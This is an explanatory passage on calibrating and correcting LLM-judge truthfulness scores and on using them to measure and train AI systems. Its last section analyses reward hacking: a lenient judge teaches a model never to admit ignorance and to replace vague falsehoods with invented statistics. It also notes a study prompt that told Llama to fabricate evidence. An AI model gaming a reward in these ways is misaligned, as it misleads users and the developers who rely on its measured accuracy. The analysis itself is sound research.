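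Quantile matching solves a related problem, which is to make a judge's ratings follow the same distribution as people's ratings. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, replace each of the judge's ratings with the human rating that has the same rank:

new rating = the human rating with the same share of ratings at or below it

If half of a judge's ratings are 4 or lower, and half of the human ratings are 3 or lower, the judge's 4 becomes a 3. The judge and the people don't have to rate the same responses for this rule to work, as long as both sets of ratings represent the same population. The rule is weakest at the top of the scale. All of a judge's ratings are at or below its highest one, so that rating always maps to the highest human rating, even if the judge gives it to most responses.

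Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on quality ratings from 1 to 5. Quantile matching ranked first overall. It reduced the typical distance from the human rating by 31%, to 0.53 points, compared with 0.57 points for isotonic regression. Additional labels helped progressively less. Across the methods that learn from one label or one batch at a time, the error after 100 labels was about 9% above the lowest error in the same run, and after 200 labels it was 5% to 6% above.

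Quantile matching suits grades of accuracy better than probabilities of truth. If people label claims only as true or false, it can return only 0 or 1. In the example above, half the claims are false and half the scores are 60 or lower, so it would turn every score up to 60 into 0 and every higher score into 1. This cut-off discards the difference between a score of 80 and one of 95.

### Claims that share a score

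Each of these rules uses only the score, so it gives any two claims with the same score the same probability. In the example, 60 true and 15 false claims scored 95. Recalibration can show that a claim with this score has an 80% chance of being true, but it can't identify which 15 are false.

Recalibration can't improve the ranking much either. Rescaling the scores in the earlier ten-claim example left the AUROC unchanged, and Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that this is true of every strictly increasing rule. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly because it creates new ties. In practice, Subasic and colleagues found a median rank correlation between judges and people of 0.494 both before and after recalibration.

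Separating claims that share a score takes more information, such as token probabilities, several runs, the scores of rival claims that DINCO uses, or features of the text itself. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for each of ten judges to predict whether its rating would come close to an expert's, using features such as the text's length, readability, topic and number of named entities. For each text, they then took a weighted average of the ratings from the judges predicted most likely to come close. The ratings were of summaries and of answers based on retrieved documents, but a fact-checker could try the same approach, for instance if a judge is less reliable on claims full of names and figures. This method takes many more labels than fitting a single curve.

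### The same score among different claims

The chance that a claim with a given score is true depends on how common true claims are in the material. In the example, 60% of true claims and 15% of false ones score 95. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is 4. By Bayes' rule:

odds that a claim with this score is true = likelihood ratio × (share of claims that are true ÷ share that are false)

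With a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds that a claim is true are 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%) if half the claims are true. If only a fifth are true, the odds fall to 4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 1 (50%).

| Share of all claims that are true | Chance that a claim scored 95 is true |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 11% | 33% |

The last row uses the share of PolitiFact's verdicts that were "true" or "mostly true" in the count that Wack and Warren cite. For claims with that share, a rule fitted on a balanced set would convert a score of 95 to an 80% probability of being true, more than double the correct figure, even though the judge is the same.

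If only the share of true claims changes, the analyst can correct the old rule by multiplying its odds by the new ratio of true to false claims and dividing by the old ratio. Going from half true to a fifth true divides all the odds by 4, so a claim at 60% drops to 27%. In Platt scaling, this changes only b, which falls from −2.125 to about −3.51.

The correction assumes that the score distributions for true claims and for false claims have each stayed the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this assumption for cases where the judge and the prompt don't change. The assumption fails if the new false claims are harder to recognise. If the share of false claims scoring 95 rises from 15% to 30%, the likelihood ratio drops to 2. When a fifth of all claims are true, a claim that scores 95 then has a 33% chance of being true, instead of 50%.

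Afrin and Shihab tested how well recalibration works on a different kind of material from the one it was fitted on. Eight small open judges rated the probability, from 0 to 1, that answers to questions from eight domains were correct. The domains included mathematics, trivia, summaries and computer code. They fitted each rule on 24 labelled answers from one domain and tested it on 24 from another, for 448 combinations of judge and domain pair. The table shows how often recalibration gave a worse Brier score than the raw ratings.

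| Rule | Labels from | Worse than raw scores | Average change in Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling | Old domain | 34% | −0.052 |
| Isotonic regression | Old domain | 33% | −0.078 |
| Temperature scaling | Old domain | 13% | −0.147 |
| Platt scaling, corrected for the share of right answers | Old domain | 49% | +0.023 |
| Platt scaling | New domain, 16 labels | 12% | −0.136 |
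| Temperature scaling | New domain, 16 labels | 9% | −0.171 |

Temperature scaling probably transfers better because it has no equivalent of b, which carries the old domain's share of right answers into the new one. But correcting for that share did not help. The correction relied on an estimate of the new share from unlabelled scores, and it made the results worse in almost half the cases. The difference in accuracy between two domains also hardly predicted how much harm Platt scaling would do. So the judges' behaviour must have changed between domains along with the share of right answers.

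The best rule lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 for the raw ratings to 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always writing 50. Most of the benefit therefore came from pulling these weak judges' extreme ratings towards the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5's raw ratings scored 0.232 on the same answers. A Platt curve from another domain raised its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by the same amount.

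Unlabelled claims can't replace those labels without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this by considering two collections of claims, one with a quarter of its claims true and the other with three quarters true, where the judge gives every claim the same score. The two collections look identical without labels, so any rule must give the same probability for both and be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

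When old and new material match, the choice of rule matters little. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), isotonic regression and a more elaborate method differed by less than 0.0004 in average loss within a single domain. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore use a simple rule and spend the money on labelling a random sample of the claims under study.

### Repeated scores and a second question

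Earlier researchers tried to get better confidence estimates from the model itself. Rivera and colleagues had GPT-4 score each LIAR statement ten times at temperature 1. They tested their distance-from-50 measure on these scores, rescaling the average distance to run from 0 to 1. Its ECE was 0.139, the lowest of the six measures they computed from repeated scores. Repetition contributed little to this result, since the same measure had an ECE of 0.168 at temperature 0, where the ten scores barely differ. Measures based only on how much the scores varied did far worse; the standard deviation had an ECE of 0.361.

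They also asked GPT-4 to rate its certainty. When it gave the truthfulness score and the certainty rating in one reply, the ECE was 0.313. When they used a second prompt to show GPT-4 its own analysis and score and ask only for the rating, the ECE fell to 0.260, and the Brier score improved from 0.355 to 0.319. With both prompts, most ratings were still between 70 and 90.

Combining the two approaches gave the lowest ECE:

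confidence = 0.9 × confidence from repeated scores + 0.1 × GPT-4's own rating

Rivera and colleagues used labelled statements to choose the weights, and the ECE fell to 0.076, but the Brier score rose from 0.291 to 0.334. These results are hard to reconcile, because confidences that close to the observed accuracy should normally give a Brier score of about 0.25 or less. GPT-4's verdicts were right about 67% of the time, so giving every verdict a confidence of 67% would have produced a Brier score of 0.22 and an ECE near zero.

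The rescaling may be part of the problem. It would assign a confidence of 0 to a statement that scored 50 in every run, although a guess between two verdicts is right about half the time. The earlier conversion, which takes the larger of s and 100 − s, avoids this.

### Calibrating one claim at a time

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a single probability for the whole answer doesn't show which parts to trust. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o-mini to split each answer into claims of at most 15 words, typically three to six per answer. Each claim then got a confidence from two sources:

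confidence = w × share of repeated answers that contain the claim + (1 − w) × confidence from checking the claim

For models such as GPT-4o, the check produced a verbal rating, which the researchers converted to a number: "high" became 0.7 and "very high" became 1. They tuned w on separate questions where they could, then applied temperature or Platt scaling to the claims' scores.

On trivia questions, GPT-4o's claim-level probabilities matched the overall frequencies better than temperature scaling of whole answers did, with an ECE of 0.006 against 0.096. But they separated right from wrong less well, with an AUROC of 0.623 against 0.765, and their Brier score was worse, at 0.208 against 0.165. Temperature scaling would therefore be better for deciding which answers to check by hand, despite its higher ECE.

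On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, the claim-level method had an ECE of 0.412 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the claim-level method's higher ECE to GPT-4o stating the same falsehood fluently each time, which keeps its confidence high. Their other figures suggest that its confidence was instead much too low. The error rate averages only 0.2% as GPT-4o's answers are accepted from most to least confident, so nearly every answer must have been marked correct.

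The danger they describe still applies to a judge that shares a misconception, because repeating the question would only produce the same wrong verdict. Abbasli and colleagues recommend outside evidence or cross-examination, in which one model questions another about its claim. Cross-examination gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.112 on the same questions, barely better than temperature scaling, and cost roughly ten times as much as a single answer.

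## Using the scores to measure and train AI systems

A judge that is often wrong about individual claims can still be useful for estimating what share of a system's claims are true. Accepted falsehoods and rejected truths partly cancel out, and a researcher who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the remaining error in the estimate with simple arithmetic. Comparing two systems is harder because the judge may make more mistakes on one than on the other. Training a system on the scores is also a problem because it changes which mistakes come up.

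### How the persuasion study measured accuracy

In their study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract checkable claims from the models' messages and leave out obvious statements and common knowledge. Their search-enabled judge scored 81% of the claims above 50.

For most of the study's comparisons, the researchers calculated the share of claims scoring above 50 in each conversation and then averaged those shares, so a conversation with two claims counts as much as one with thirty. This may be why the paper gives the overall share of inaccurate claims as 19% in one place and 16% in another.

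The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. Its correlations with the individual fact-checkers were 0.69 and 0.84, and their correlation with each other was 0.67, so the judge agreed with each of them at least as well as they agreed with each other. But the researchers chose the 198 test messages so that their accuracy scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, while most claims in the full data scored high. The wider spread raises the correlation. If scores in the full data were two thirds as spread out, the standard formula would put the correlation there at about 0.72.

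All 198 messages also came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they can't show whether the judge is equally reliable on claims by GPT-4.5 or Grok-3.

### Correcting a share of true claims

Two error rates are enough to correct an overall share. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. The claims it accepts are a mixture of true and false ones:

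observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. These values are illustrative, because Hackenburg and colleagues report correlations instead of error rates. An observed share of 81% is then corrected to (0.81 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or 78.5%. The correction is small because 81% is close to 86%, the share at which the two kinds of error cancel. It is larger for shares further from 86%, so an observed 62% becomes 49%.

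The same errors shrink the measured differences between systems. This judge accepts 30% of claims from a system that is always wrong and 95% from one that is always right. Measured gaps are therefore 65% as large as true ones, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 13.

The corrected share depends heavily on the error rates. The observed 81% becomes 69% with a specificity of 0.50, and about 55% with GPT-4's rates on LIAR, where it accepted 91% of true statements and 69% of false ones.

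Small labelled samples also leave the rates uncertain. If the illustrative values came from 160 true and 40 false claims, the corrected 78.5% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Scoring another hundred thousand claims would hardly reduce that margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled claims.

### Which comparisons survive the judge's errors

In the study, a prompt that told models to persuade with facts and evidence made them more persuasive, but the judge accepted fewer of their claims. The table gives figures from the third experiment, with and without the correction at the illustrative error rates.

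| Model | Accepted, information prompt | Accepted, other prompts | Corrected, information prompt | Corrected, other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 84% | 90% | 84% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72% | 82% | 65% | 80% |
| Grok-3 | 45% | 73% | 23% | 66% |

If the judge's error rates are the same under both kinds of prompt, the real drop for the March version of GPT-4o is about 25 points rather than the reported 16. The researchers assigned prompts and issues at random, so a difference in topics can't explain the drop.

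The kind of claim did change, however. Under the information prompt, the March GPT-4o was asked for new facts the user was unlikely to know, and it made 28 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 9 under other prompts. A search may fail to confirm an obscure statistic even when it is correct. If the judge accepted 95% of true claims under other prompts but only 73% of the more obscure true claims under the information prompt, the whole 16-point gap would appear even if accuracy had not changed.

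That explanation is less convincing for Grok-3, because it would require the judge to accept only 52% of true claims under the information prompt. The study counts a score of exactly 50 as inaccurate, but unconfirmed claims clustering at that score can't fully explain the result either. Moving 16% of claims from 100 to 50 would lower the mean score by 8 points, but the March GPT-4o's mean fell by 15, from 73 to 59. The direction of the result is therefore probably right, but its size is uncertain.

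Smaller differences could more easily come from a change in the judge's error rate. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. For the Llama models, this lowered the share of accepted claims by 2.2 percentage points. If 80% of the claims were true, a judge that accepted about three percentage points fewer of the true ones would produce the same drop, even if the claims were no less accurate.

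When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive, the share of accepted claims was only 2.5 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt. The model may not have followed the instruction, the ordinary prompt may already have led it to make up nearly as much evidence, or the judge may have accepted made-up claims. Checking a sample of the claims by hand would help to tell these explanations apart.

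Comparisons across experiments look unreliable. Under the other prompts, the judge accepted 70% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment and 82% in the third, although both experiments used the same 697 issues. The rate for the August GPT-4o also rose, from 82% to 90%. A change in the models, the judge or the way GPT-4o extracted claims could explain these increases. The paper's finding that GPT-4.5 was less accurate than the much older GPT-3.5 is safer because it compares models within the second experiment. The paper's figure of more than 30% inaccurate claims for GPT-4.5 also comes from the second experiment, and would be much lower if calculated from the third.

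### When the errors depend on style

The correction can widen a false gap between two systems if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose 70% of each system's claims are true, and the judge accepts 95% of the true claims from both. It accepts 20% of the false claims from the system that writes plainly, but 45% of those from the more fluent one. The judge therefore accepts 72.5% of all claims from the first system and 80% from the second. Correcting both shares with the average specificity of 0.675 gives 64% and 76%, so the gap grows from 7.5 points to 12.

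Separate error rates for each system would solve this, and separate rates for each topic are needed for the same reason. If a judge is less accurate on economics than on health, and one system's claims are more often about economics, a single pair of rates will misstate the difference between the systems.

Using several judges doesn't reveal a bias they share. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that in a simple statistical model, even unlimited scores from a panel of judges can't show whether the judges agree because of an answer's quality or because of something else, such as its length. Its method therefore also rewrites texts to change the formatting or wording while keeping the content, has the same judges score both versions, and gives less weight to patterns in the scores that respond to the rewriting.

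On tasks with two possible verdicts, the method raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points over the best existing way of combining judges. It helped much less on LIAR2, a set of political statements, where it reached 68.6% accuracy compared with 67.8% for a majority vote of 20 small open judges. Those judges may have lacked the relevant facts, and reweighting can't make up for that.

A researcher comparing two systems can use the same rewriting step. One model restates both systems' claims in the same plain style, and the judge scores them again. If the gap between the systems' scores shrinks a lot, style probably caused part of the original gap.

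### Combining a few human labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to measure the judge's average error directly. People label a small random sample of the claims, and the judge scores both those claims and a much larger unlabelled set:

estimate = λ × mean judge verdict on unlabelled claims + mean over labelled claims of (human label − λ × judge verdict)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. At 1, it is the share of claims the judge accepts, plus the human acceptance rate minus the judge's in a labelled sample. For example, suppose the judge accepts 81% of 10,000 claims. If it accepts 82% of a labelled sample of 200 and people accept 76%, the estimate at λ = 1 is 81 − 6, or 75%.

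The method needs a labelled sample drawn from the same material as the rest. Such a sample includes the judge's errors in the proportions in which they occur, so the method works even if the judge is lenient or worse on some topics than others. The 198 messages in the persuasion study don't meet this condition for the study as a whole, because they came from one model and over-represented inaccurate messages.

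With far more unlabelled than labelled claims and the best λ, the uncertainty depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on single claims:

variance of the estimate ≈ variance with human labels alone × (1 − ρ²)

The illustrative judge has a ρ of 0.68 when 78.5% of claims are true. With 200 human labels, using the judge's scores reduces the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.1, the same as having 373 human labels and no judge. So even a fairly good judge helps less than doubling the number of labels would.

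Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, found gains of roughly this size when they adapted the method to estimate how many of the top four search results on Amazon were relevant to the query. Human labels for 30 queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 300 queries cut it to 3.45, about the same reduction as having people label 20 more queries.

Judging far more than 300 queries brought no clear benefit. For 60,000 queries, the paper reports a standard error of 3.50 in one table and 4.45 in another, for what appears to be the same setup. With the best weight, extra verdicts shouldn't make the estimate less precise, so part of the difference is probably noise from using only 50 repeated samples.

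Divekar and Majumder then compared Amazon's existing search in an Indian shopping app with two versions in which a language model first rewrote the customer's query. They had labels for 100 queries and Claude's verdicts on 8,400 others. The table shows the estimated share of relevant results in the top four. They disguised the real shares, so only the differences are informative.

| Estimate | Existing search | Rewriting, version 1 | Rewriting, version 2 |
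| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| People alone, partial match counts as irrelevant | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Combined, partial match counts as irrelevant | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| People alone, partial match counts as relevant | 93.0% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Combined, partial match counts as relevant | 89.5% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

The combined estimates follow whichever definition people used, even though the judge's verdicts are the same in both cases. A fact-checker could use this to handle half-true claims. If people label them false, the estimate counts them as false, regardless of how a score of 50 is classified.

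The method was less successful at choosing between the two new versions. In a later test with real customers, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.1% and version 2 by 1.7%. The judge alone had rated version 2 slightly higher. Divekar and Majumder say their method correctly predicted the winner. But the combined estimates put version 1 ahead by 0.9 points under one definition and version 2 ahead by 0.1 under the other, and these differences are too small to establish with 100 labels.

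The main comparison in the persuasion study shows a much larger gap, so it would need few labels. If people labeled 200 random claims from each of the March GPT-4o's two conditions, each from a different conversation, the combined estimate of the gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points, assuming the illustrative error rates. The estimate would remain valid even if the judge were harsher on obscure facts.

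### Truthfulness as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same prompt, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward of the reply − mean reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

If every reply to a prompt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is a problem when the judge rates almost everything 95.

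A judge that adds ten points to every score does no harm here, because the group's mean rises by ten as well. A judge that accepts too many false claims does real damage, because it can make guessing pay. Suppose a reply earns 1 if the judge accepts its claim, −1 if the judge rejects it, and 0 if the model says that it doesn't know. For a guess with a chance p of being true:

expected reward = 2 × (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)) − 1

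With a perfect judge, guessing earns more than admitting ignorance only when p is above 50%, but with the illustrative judge the threshold drops to 31%. If a judge accepts 69% of false claims, as GPT-4 did on LIAR, even a claim that is certainly false earns 0.38 on average, so training on that judge would teach a model never to admit ignorance.

Training also favours whichever false claims the judge overrates. Suppose 60% of a model's claims are true, and the judge accepts 95% of those. Three quarters of the false claims are vague, and the judge accepts 20% of them. The rest are invented statistics, and it accepts 60% of them. The judge therefore accepts 30% of all false claims, and the measured share of true claims is 69% instead of 60%.

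If training turns all the vague falsehoods into invented statistics, the observed share rises to 81%, although still only 60% of claims are true. Correcting it with the old error rates would give 78.5%, which looks like a large improvement. The developer therefore can't use error rates measured before training to check the result, and needs fresh human labels on what the trained model writes.

### Two reward levels, three levels or a hundred

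Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested whether a reward should treat "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. They used GRPO to train two open models on factual questions, and an automatic verifier decided whether each answer was correct. A binary reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". A three-level reward instead gave 0 for admitting uncertainty.

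In a group with one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the binary reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from that group. The three-level reward gives "I don't know" a higher advantage than the wrong answer. If the group also contains a correct answer, both schemes favour the correct answer.

The table shows averages over four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents to consult. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

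| Model | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| | Three levels | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| | Three levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |
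| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| | Three levels | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, documents | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% | 45% |
| | Binary | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 49% |
| | Three levels | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 72% |

Binary rewards almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without documents, the models gave wrong answers to most of the questions they had previously declined. Compared with binary rewards, three-level rewards cut wrong answers by more than half in every setting, but they also lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 10 percentage points.

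Wei and colleagues summarise each model by subtracting its number of wrong answers from its number of correct ones. This measure favours the model trained on the three-level reward, because that reward uses the same values. Based on the counts themselves, the three-level reward is still the better choice in all four settings if a wrong answer does at least 0.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

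The experiment uses at most three levels, so it can't show whether a 0-to-100 truthfulness score would do better still. A numerical score is attractive because it can break ties. With a cut-off of 50, for example, replies scored 95 and 60 both pass, and only a numerical reward teaches the model to prefer the first.

GRPO can also turn small differences into large ones. Suppose four replies score 95, 95, 95 and 90. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives the first three an advantage of 0.58 and the last one −1.73. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, so a five-point difference, which may only reflect how the judge rounded, counts as much as the difference between true and false.

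A binary reward with a cut-off of 50 avoids this by giving all four replies the same reward, but noise is still a problem near the cut-off, where a score of 49 instead of 51 flips the reward. Averaging several runs of the judge reduces the noise for both kinds of reward. With numerical rewards, a developer can also skip groups whose scores differ by less than the judge's usual variation between runs.

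Replies that make no checkable claim need a separate rule. Hackenburg and colleagues could leave such conversations out of their averages, but a training program has to give every reply a reward. Rescaling each score as score ÷ 50 − 1 gives a clear falsehood −1 and a clear truth 1, so "I don't know" can get 0. If the reward is the average over a reply's claims, a model can score well by making one safe claim and leaving out everything useful. If the reward is the sum, a model gains by adding claims that the judge is likely to accept, which also gives it more chances to exploit the judge's errors.
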